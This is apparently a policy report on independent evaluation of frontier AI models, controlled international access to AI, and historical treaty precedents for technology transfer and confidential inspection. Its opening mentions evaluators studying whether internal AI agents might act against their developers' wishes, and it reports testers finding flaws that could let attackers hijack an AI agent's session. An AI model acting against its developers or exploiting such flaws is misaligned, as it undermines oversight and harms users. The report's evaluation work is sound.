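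Other evaluations have needed much less redaction. In early 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* identifies in the text every redaction that was important to its conclusions. An evaluator can probably explain whether a model is dangerous without revealing how to build it, but explaining why a company is progressing so quickly partly involves describing its methods.

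METR's access also changed what the public learnt. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same document, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

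METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not check its findings against the private data, but they did get a second opinion that was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public account.

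An earlier review had a similar result. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In both cases, closer examination changed confidence in the company's argument more than it changed the final verdict on risk.

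#### Narrower rights to redact

Under a separate arrangement announced in October 2026, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this access as a substitute for publishing information that could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic also accepted tighter limits on its power to redact than before. It cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

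The team must keep its work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It normally cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. Full white-box access would reveal the architecture, so the team may learn a great deal about how the company manages risk and still be unable to run some of the deepest tests on a model.

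Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, and only METR has employee-like access.

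Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. The comparison is weak on one important point, because METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have. A company and an evaluator could reduce this imbalance by letting an independent referee read disputed passages in private, as judges do with confidential documents.

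### The European Union's powers

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The public receives only a summary of the training data. Most open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

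If the documents are not enough, Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must explain the purpose and set a deadline. Under Article 92, it can then test the model if the information was insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not mention weights, but "other technical means" probably covers white-box tests on the developer's machines.

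The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict the sale of a model or order the developer to withdraw the model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 78 requires officials and outside experts to keep the developer's secrets confidential, request only what is strictly necessary, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Many source-code clauses make an exception for specific investigations. An Article 92 evaluation would fit that exception better than routine inspection of every product would, because it concerns one model and requires stated reasons.

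Under Article 78, the Commission may also share confidential information with a regulator outside the European Union if the two have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. With such an agreement, Kenya's government could in principle learn what European evaluators had found in a model that Kenyan hospitals use, without having to test the model itself. But the Commission would not be obliged to share those findings.

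These powers would have prevented some of METR's difficulties, since a developer cannot simply drop a question that the Commission is entitled to ask. But the public could learn less from a confidential official inquiry than it learnt from METR's report. Official procedure may also be so slow that the developer replaces the model before the Commission has finished requesting documents, asking further questions and arranging tests.

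### Voluntary testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US and UK governments mostly test models by agreement with the companies that develop them. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, obtained similar access, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company.

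The companies later gave the testers more access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025), OpenAI described giving the British testers versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and access to the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. The testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses. The American testers found two previously unknown flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI chose what to publish, but it had little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own product.

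The two institutes have similar expertise, but CAISI has more bargaining power. A developer that disappoints CAISI has to consider what else the US government might do, especially after the order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026. The British government has no comparable power over an American company, and Anthropic left the British institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may also trust US officials more with its trade secrets because they commit a federal crime if they disclose them without authorisation, although Britain could offer similar legal protection.

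Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have since signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters noted in the story NDTV carried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. A company that expects a bad result could pick a lenient evaluator or offer only shallow access, so voluntary testing works less well for the developers that most need checking.

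### Arrangements between countries

All these evaluators work for, or at the invitation of, organisations in rich countries. Proposals for extending controlled access to other countries take three main forms: shared use of an interface, local hosting by a licensed body, and certification of national regulators.

#### Shared interfaces

Several governments could jointly buy access to a model and divide it among their hospitals, schools and researchers. Twenty small health ministries would have more bargaining power together than separately and could insist on a fixed price, tests in local languages and long notice before any change to the model. The developer would keep the weights and could suspend one misbehaving user without cutting off the others.

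Safety institutes could share access in a similar way. One institute could examine a model in depth and give the others its findings, so the developer would have to trust only one group of outsiders with its secrets. The others would depend on that institute's honesty, which is a serious problem if its government also promotes the developer's exports. Rotating the task among countries, or adding one foreign tester to each team, would make a biased report less likely.

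#### Licensed hosts

A developer could also place its weights with a licensed body in each country or region. The body would run the model in a local data centre under agreed security rules, and ministries would send it their questions. Patient records would stay in the country, and a broken internet cable or a billing dispute would not stop the service. The licence could require background checks for staff, two people present for any work on the servers, and regular inspections by the developer.

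A separate cloud that Microsoft offered in Germany from 2016 is a partial precedent. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018, saying that the service's isolation limited the flexibility customers wanted, and closed it in 2021. T-Systems had to protect customers' data from Microsoft. A licensed AI host would also have to protect the developer's weights from the host's own government, which is considerably harder if that government can send police into the data centre.

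Hosting models regionally instead of nationally would leave fewer copies to guard against theft, but most countries would then rely on a neighbour for access. Secure enclaves, which hide data from the operator of the computer that processes it, may reduce the risk further. Until developers trust such protections, they are more likely to place an older model with a foreign host than their newest one.

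#### Certified jurisdictions

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work in roughly four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each government's own regulator applies them to the developers in its territory.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's system of regulation meets the standards.
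4. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering work similarly. The design protects trade secrets because a Californian developer would open its models to US regulators rather than international inspectors. Trager and colleagues also warn that governments might try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain leading companies' technology. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. The same organisation or another one would help spread safe AI technology and its benefits.

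Certification would give a poorer country assurance about the models it imports, which today would require its own evaluators and the cooperation of foreign developers. But it would be hard to enforce against the largest countries. Small exporters could hardly risk losing their main markets, but if the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to refuse any product that an American model had helped to design or make. Their threat to do so becomes less credible as companies use AI in more of their work.

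Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would control trade in chips instead. An international agency would certify national regulation, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Customs officers can recognise a chip more easily than a product that contains the work of an AI model. Belfield adds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the supply chains for export-controlled nuclear goods, each of which has between six and 59 manufacturers. Evaluators would test models through structured access, and perhaps with the weights themselves.

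Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could make significant progress without ever more computing power. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which gives some reason for concern. But frontier developers still need enormous numbers of chips, so refusing to sell them chips would hurt them.

### Whether revocable access offers any security

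Critics of controlled access object that a country has no security if someone else can switch off its AI. Their objection gained support in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening, regardless of their contracts, because a contract with a company does not bind the company's government.

How much a customer loses when its access is cut off depends on the backup it has prepared. Suppose a ministry's usual model gives good answers to 90 out of 100 medical questions, and an open-weight model gives good answers to 80. If the ministry has already installed and tested the open-weight model, its clinics get ten fewer good answers per hundred questions after a cut-off. If it has prepared nothing, they lose all 90, perhaps for months. The backup costs money, since the ministry needs chips and engineers it will seldom use, but far less than developing a frontier model.

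A licensed host could offer more protection if the agreement let it run the existing version for a year after the developer withdrew, unless the host had broken the rules. The country would at first lose only updates and support, and would have a year to find a replacement. However, the supplier's government might refuse to let the weights leave its territory on those terms, because it could no longer stop their use in an emergency.

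Owning a copy also carries a security risk, because the ministry has to fix newly discovered weaknesses itself. A country that received the best model of 2024 and nothing since would now have a dependable but badly outdated system. That may be good enough for translating leaflets or sorting X-rays, but not for defending a power grid against attackers who use current models.

A developer's power to revoke access matters less for safety testing if the regulator can retaliate. A developer that shuts out the European Commission risks a fine and the loss of the European market. A small country's regulator has much less leverage, and METR has only its reputation and the right to publish. These evaluators need allies, such as a group of countries that will not buy a model until someone they trust has tested it.

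The objection to controlled access is hardest to answer for a country that wants to build its own AI, since using a model through an interface does not teach anyone to train a frontier model. Major developers' terms of service also generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to develop a competing model.

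## Have treaty duties to transfer technology worked?

Supporters of a duty to share want governments to promise to transfer the technology itself, including the know-how that controlled access does not provide. Governments have made similar promises about seabed mining, industrial technology, substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, vaccines and nuclear power, and the results have varied widely.

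### The duty on seabed miners

The strictest duty appeared in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which calls the deep seabed beyond national waters, along with its minerals, the common heritage of mankind. Only a few companies and institutes in industrial countries seemed able to mine it, so the negotiators required each company applying for a contract to propose an area large enough for two mines. The International Seabed Authority, which issues the contracts, would reserve one half for developing countries and for the Enterprise, the Authority's own planned mining company. *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (Stoll, 1995) explains that this system could work only if whoever mined the reserved half could get the necessary technology.

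Article 5 of the convention's third annex was meant to make sure that they could. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) still prints the article, with a note that it no longer applies. Every mining contract would have obliged the company to make its technology available to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked. The duty covered equipment and also manuals, designs, training and technical advice, so it included know-how. It had several limits:

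- The Enterprise had to pay a "fair and reasonable" commercial price.
- It could use the duty only if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market.
- Either side could take a dispute over the price to binding arbitration, and a company that had asked too much had 45 days to improve its offer before the Authority could penalise it.
- The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

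A miner could use another company's equipment that was not generally on sale only if the owner promised in writing to license it to the Enterprise as well. If the Enterprise still could not get the technology it needed, the Authority could call together the governments with access to it, and those governments then had to take "effective measures" to supply it.

These terms answered the objection that companies would have to give their technology away, since the Enterprise would pay for it, but the United States still refused them. In a statement on 9 July 1982, President Ronald Reagan gave "mandatory transfer of private technology" as one reason for not signing (Reagan Library, 1982). He also objected to the voting rules and to a procedure that could impose amendments on the United States without its approval. The conference had adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.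 But the countries that voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output, according to Reagan, and they included several whose companies were expected to supply the technology.

The convention did not come into force until November 1994, a delay that Stoll attributes mainly to industrial countries' resistance to the mining rules. By then, governments had negotiated a second agreement, which removed Article 5. The Enterprise and developing countries must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot get it, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to cooperate, "consistent with the effective protection of intellectual property rights". The new agreement applied from the day the convention came into force, so no company ever had to transfer technology under Article 5.

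The industrial countries had made the change a condition of joining. Stoll adds that the duty had become less important to its supporters, because seabed mining looked less profitable than it had in the 1970s and the equipment had become easier to buy. Developing countries had also failed in their wider campaign for international rules on technology transfer, and TRIPS was about to strengthen intellectual property rights.

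Nobody tried compulsory licensing under Article 5, so the article is poor evidence on whether such licensing works. It is better evidence that supplier countries can block such a duty even when a large majority votes for it. The convention now has 169 member states and the European Union, but the United States has still not joined. The National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States adopted a faster procedure for companies that want to mine beyond US jurisdiction.

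Another clause in the same convention survived. It lets coastal countries require foreign fishing fleets to train local people and transfer fisheries technology in return for permission to fish in their waters. Stoll cites the lawyer M.C.W. Pinto's observation that developing countries most often pressed for transfer clauses where they controlled a resource and had something to offer in exchange. They could offer a seabed miner only their consent to the treaty.

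### Softer terms for the high seas

Governments chose much softer wording in 2023, when they agreed on a treaty to protect marine life in waters beyond national jurisdiction. Under the treaty, the parties "shall cooperate to achieve the transfer of marine technology" (United Nations, 2023). The transfer must be on "fair and most favourable terms", but also on mutually agreed terms and with due regard for the rights of the technology's owners, so an owner can still refuse.

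Unlike many treaties with such clauses, this one has a committee to assess what developing countries need and review what other countries have provided. Governments must report to it, and it will measure progress against agreed indicators. This could make it harder for a rich country to describe its ordinary aid as technology transfer.

It is too early to judge the results of the BBNJ treaty. It came into force on 17 January 2026 and had 104 parties by October, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*. The parties will first meet in January 2027, and the special fund for training and technology transfer is unlikely to operate for at least two years. Experience under an older biodiversity treaty suggests that relying on goodwill may raise little money. Its voluntary fund for payments from companies that use genetic data had received $6,000 from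 two companies after more than a year and a half.

### Incentives under TRIPS

Article 66.2 of TRIPS has a longer record. It requires developed countries to give companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, the poorest group in the UN's classification. ICTSD's *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* quotes the article's purpose, which is to help these countries create "a sound and viable technological base". Governments must offer incentives to comply, but they don't have to ensure that any technology is transferred.

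Since 2003, developed countries have had to report each year on what they do to encourage technology transfer to least developed countries (LDCs). Suerie Moon, then a researcher at Harvard University, studied the reports for 1999 to 2007 in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (2008). She found them difficult to assess because governments had no agreed definition of technology transfer, according to IP-Watch's *Panel policy answers needed to boost technology transfer to LDCs* (2008). One government might count only the licensing of a production process, while another might also count scholarships and trade fairs. A decade later, WTO members were still using "technology transfer" and "incentives" in different ways.

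An updated analysis, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon 2011), found "little evidence" that Article 66.2 had produced significant incentives "beyond business-as-usual". For example, if a government already spent €10 million a year on training engineers in Tanzania, it could accurately list this programme in its report every year even though Article 66.2 had not changed anything.

Moon's evidence comes from governments' own reports, which cannot show how much technology reached a country or whether it would have arrived anyway. The article may have had effects that do not appear in these reports. But governments had good reason to report their successes, and after more than a decade they had reported few. No least developed country has tried to enforce the article through a WTO dispute. A poor country that did so would risk annoying its aid donors, and winning would only oblige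 the other government to offer better incentives.

The article also targets the countries where incentives are least likely to work. The economist Dominique Foray told the same 2008 panel that foreign investment spreads knowledge where local people and companies can absorb it, and that this ability attracts more investment. He said the gap between middle-income and low-income countries was growing. A tax break may persuade a company to license a process to an experienced factory in Vietnam, but it will rarely cover the cost of building that experience from nothing in Chad.

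### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The most successful transfer arrangement is part of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Developing countries used small amounts of CFCs in 1987, but their use was growing, and China and India declined to join until richer countries agreed to help pay for replacements. In 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund and gave developing countries an extra ten years to phase out the main chemicals.

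Article 10A, which they added at the same time, requires each party to take "every practicable step" to see that the best available substitutes reach developing countries quickly, on "fair and most favourable conditions". This is still a duty to try. The important difference from TRIPS is that another article obliges developed countries to finance the fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of the change, meaning the extra cost over carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory must spend $2 million on new equipment but will save $500,000 in running costs, the fund can pay the remaining $1.5 million. It can also pay for patents, designs and royalties.

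By the early 2020s, the fund had approved about $4 billion for thousands of projects in more than 140 countries, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the projects. For larger programmes, the fund pays in instalments and can reduce a grant if the country misses its targets. Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by 2010, as the treaty required. Scientists advising the parties expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

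The fund was only one reason for this success. Developed countries had produced most of the CFCs, and the treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave governments another reason to join. But without the fund, several large developing countries might not have joined, and their growing industries could have undone much of what the others achieved.

#### When the owner would not sell

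Even with money available, some companies could not get a licence on terms they could accept. The best known case was HFC-134a, a substitute for the CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners. A few chemical companies held the patents and the process know-how. According to Jayashree Watal, an Indian trade official and researcher, when Indian producers sought the technology in the 1990s, one supplier asked for $25 million, while the Indian side thought a fair price was $2 million to $8 million. As alternatives, the supplier proposed majority ownership of a joint venture or limits on exports from India.

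The supplier was presumably worried about competition. A refrigerator factory that switched to HFC-134a would become its customer, but an Indian chemical plant that made HFC-134a could undercut the supplier around the world. The fund therefore did more to help companies use substitutes than to help them make the newest ones. The Indian company SRF eventually developed its own process for making HFC-134a.

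Some refrigerator makers avoided the need for HFC-134a, which was patented, by using a different coolant. In 1992, the environmental group Greenpeace worked with an East German manufacturer on a refrigerator cooled with propane and butane. Greenpeace did not patent the design, and manufacturers in China and elsewhere adopted the technology.

### Vaccines during and after COVID-19

In May 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) and Costa Rica launched a voluntary pool through which companies could share patents, data and know-how for COVID-19 products. Spain's national research council and the US National Institutes of Health contributed some technologies, and the Taiwanese company Medigen offered its vaccine in 2023. None of the makers of the main Western vaccines took part, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and dangerous. WHO replaced the pool with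 a broader programme in 2024.

The British company AstraZeneca shared more technology outside the pool than any large company shared through it. In June 2020, it licensed the vaccine it was developing with the University of Oxford to the Serum Institute of India, which was to make one billion doses for low- and middle-income countries. The Serum Institute was already the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, so it had factories and experienced staff. AstraZeneca helped it learn how to make the vaccine, and international donors paid for part of the production in advance. Oxford had wanted the vaccine to be widely available, and AstraZeneca had promised not to profit from it during the pandemic.

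The Serum Institute later made well over a billion doses. But in March 2021, as infections rose in India, the Indian government largely stopped exports for several months. African countries that had expected these doses through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, had to wait. Although the transfer made India less dependent on European factories, it left other countries relying on Indian exports. A regional AI host could create a similar problem for its neighbours.

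#### The mRNA hub in South Africa

WHO tried to reduce this dependence in 2021 by setting up a hub in South Africa that would teach other countries to make mRNA vaccines, the type sold by Pfizer and Moderna. The US company Moderna had already said it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it declined to share its know-how with the hub. Scientists at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, worked from published information instead and had made a small laboratory batch of a similar vaccine by early 2022.

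Afrigen's success shows that skilled people can reproduce some technology without its owner's help. However, making a laboratory batch is much easier than building a factory that can make millions of identical doses and satisfy a regulator. When WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023, the hub still had no authorised vaccine. It had started later than Moderna and with far less money, so its progress alone doesn't show how much difference Moderna's refusal made. But Moderna could have told Afrigen which methods had failed and given it production data that regulators would accept. Its patent promise gave Afrigen legal permission but did not provide this information.

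#### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments had these experiences in mind when they negotiated the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. Article 11 requires each party, "as appropriate", to promote, facilitate or incentivise technology transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms" (WHO, 2025). The word "willingly" makes it even harder than usual to argue that an owner must negotiate.

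Governments accepted somewhat firmer duties over technology they own or pay for. They must take measures, where feasible, to make licences for their own health technologies more available. They must also develop policies on access conditions in public research grants, and these conditions could include licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Such conditions may help because they are easiest to agree on before a company has invested in the product, as Oxford's influence over AstraZeneca suggests.

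The agreement is also firmer about products than about technology. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of its production of vaccines, tests and treatments, under a binding contract. At least half of that would be donated, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. If a company made 100 million doses a month, WHO could expect up to 20 million, at least 10 million of them free, but the company would keep its know-how.

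The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not in force. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them, and it then needs 60 ratifications. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). After a ninth round of talks in November, they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Three more rounds will follow from January to March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*).

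The main dispute is about what companies must sign. Buder reports that more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed draft standard contracts in December 2025. Governments disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost all the regional groups stressed the need for contracts when talks resumed in September 2026.

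Developing countries hope to use their pathogen samples as leverage, much as coastal countries use their fish. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, doubts this will work. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he points out that a company can often get the same pathogen from another source, and that it may be impossible to prove which sample or genetic sequence the company used. He would impose the obligations when a company asks to sell its product, because governments have reliable power over it then. The source-code clauses in trade agreements restrict this power over software companies.

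### Nuclear power and the risk of misuse

Sharing nuclear technology has always raised the concern that the recipient will build a weapon, whereas a vaccine licence carries little such risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, bans new nuclear-armed states and promises help with civilian nuclear technology. Under Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. Parties that are able to must also help develop nuclear energy further, with particular regard to developing countries.

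The article places the duty on governments but does not specify what any of them must supply. Companies and state enterprises sell reactors under government licence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a technical cooperation programme, funded largely by voluntary contributions, which has helped many countries use radiation in medicine and farming. Few poor countries have nuclear power stations, because these cost billions of dollars and need a large electricity grid and trained staff.

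Suppliers became more cautious after India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common export rules. They were most reluctant to export enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can make material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel. Iran and other countries have complained that such restrictions deny them their rights under Article IV.

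#### Whether civilian help led to weapons

Researchers disagree about how much civilian nuclear help has raised the risk of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle.

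But a country that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian nuclear help, which may explain some of the link between such help and weapons programmes. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that a power programme gives a country more technical ability but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

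These findings are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of help. Training scientists and supplying research reactors can spread useful skills with few political ties, while a nuclear power station can tie a country to its fuel supplier for decades. This suggests that the form of an AI transfer may matter as much as the amount. Providing an AI service that the supplier can observe and suspend is more like supplying the power station, while sharing know-how is more like training scientists.

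Nuclear suppliers have also found ways to let others use a sensitive technology without sharing the knowledge behind it. Enrichment plants in France and the United States use European centrifuges under "black box" terms, which let operators run the machines without learning how to make them. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply is cut off for political reasons. The reserve partly addresses the complaint that access can be revoked, because no supplier's government can close it alone.

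### How AI compares

| Case | Money | Owner's consent | Recipient's capacity | Misuse risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining (1982) | Recipient pays a commercial price | Given in advance, as a condition of the mining contract | Very low: the Enterprise was only a plan | Low | Industrial countries refused, and the duty never applied |
| High-seas biodiversity (2023) | Special fund not yet operating | Needed | Varies, with a committee to assess needs | Low | Too early to judge |
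| TRIPS Article 66.2 | Incentives of no set size | Needed | Lowest, since it covers only the poorest countries | Depends on the technology | Little evidence of extra incentives |
| Montreal Protocol | About $4 billion by the early 2020s | Needed, but many buyers had alternatives | Existing factories | Low, though some substitutes warm the climate | CFC use almost ended, but some licences were unaffordable |
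| AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute | Sales and advance funding from donors | Given | Very high | Low | Over a billion doses, interrupted by an export ban |
| mRNA hub | Public grants | Moderna declined to share know-how | Skilled scientists, little large-scale production | Low | Laboratory batch, but no authorised vaccine by May 2023 |
| Pandemic Agreement, Article 11 | No set amount | Needed | Varies | Low for most products | Not yet open for signature |
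| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV | Commercial sales and voluntary contributions | Needed, along with an export licence | Low in most poor countries | High for enrichment and reprocessing | Wide civilian use, disputed effect on weapons |

The large successes in the table combined money, a willing owner or a good alternative, and a recipient that already had factories. The wording of the duty seems to have mattered less. AstraZeneca had no treaty duty, and the Montreal Protocol's clause on technology is only a little firmer than the high seas treaty's. But a treaty duty to pay mattered under Montreal, because it gave developing countries a reason to join and gave factories the means to change. The cases differ in too many other ways to prove which feature was decisive.

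AI has the same ownership problem as HFC-134a and the mRNA vaccines. A few companies hold the know-how, and a recipient that learnt it could become a competitor. For ordinary uses such as translation, open-weight models could be like the unpatented refrigerator, since a ministry can adopt one without anyone's consent. They help less if the ministry needs the most capable model or wants to learn how to train one.

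As with other technologies, countries differ in their capacity to use AI. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates could put a licensed model to use fairly quickly because they have engineers and data centres. For the poorest countries, a tax incentive for AI companies to transfer technology would probably achieve no more than Article 66.2 has. If governments tried one, they should at least agree on what counts as a transfer and record what companies were already doing, so they could tell whether the incentive had any effect.

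Rich countries have less to gain from sharing AI than they had from paying developing countries to stop using CFCs. When a factory in India stopped using CFCs, it also helped protect people in Europe and the United States. A model that detects crop disease in Kenya does little to protect Americans, though helping Kenya secure its AI systems against criminals might protect them. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better precedent for paying to spread safety measures than for a duty to hand over frontier models.

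The risk of misuse makes AI more like nuclear power than like refrigerators, but the compromise used for nuclear exports is hard to copy. Exporters can sell a reactor and withhold enrichment technology because the two are separate, but a clinic and an attacker can use the same AI weights. Reactors also need new fuel, so their suppliers keep influence over buyers after the sale, while a developer loses that influence once it hands over weights.

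A duty to share output, like the one in the Pandemic Agreement, would avoid much of this difficulty. Frontier developers could, for example, reserve 2 per cent of their computing capacity for public services in poorer countries, half of it free and half at cost, without handing over any model weights. Governments would have to attach the duty to something developers want, such as permission to sell in a large market or public money for data centres.

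## Have inspectors kept commercial secrets?

A developer that keeps its weights and shares only the model's output may still have to let outsiders check the model. Developers fear that inspectors will leak what they see to competitors or foreign governments. Supporters of inspection reply that chemical companies and uranium enrichment plants have admitted international inspectors for decades. However, a similar inspection plan for biological weapons failed in 2001, partly because drug companies feared losing trade secrets.

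### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also opens civilian chemical plants to inspection, because some chemicals with ordinary uses can be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks and a raw material for mustard gas.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check whether a plant has made or diverted dangerous chemicals. They can usually do this without learning the plant's catalysts, operating temperatures and costs, which are mostly what the company wants to protect.

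Under rules called managed access, a site may shield sensitive items but must still answer the inspectors' question. The rules are most detailed for challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. If it blocks one way of getting the answer, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another. For example, a company that covers a reactor's control panel might let inspectors take a sample from the pipe instead. The host can also limit the analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present. The OPCW's instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with the OPCW's database, so an inspector who tested a new drug ingredient would see that it was not a listed chemical but would not learn its formula.

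The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* adds rules for the inspectors and their paperwork:

- Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and may not record unrelated things they see by chance.
- The host can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant.
- Plans and photographs may stay under lock and key at the plant.
- The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.
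- Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

The annex also says the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak a secret. The U.S. Code partly fills this gap for American companies, which can claim compensation from their own government. It also provides for barring from the United States anyone who trades in the leaked information.

In the late 1980s, chemical companies let several governments hold trial inspections at working plants to test the rules proposed for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main US chemical industry association later supported the treaty. It had a commercial reason to do so, because countries in the treaty must restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

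#### The record since 1997

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industrial inspection in August 2015 (OPCW 2015). Its annual figures show another 1,682 from 2016 to 2024 (OPCW 2025), for a total of at least 4,682. China received its 500th in 2024, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. All five inspections in Britain in 2025 ended without incident, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

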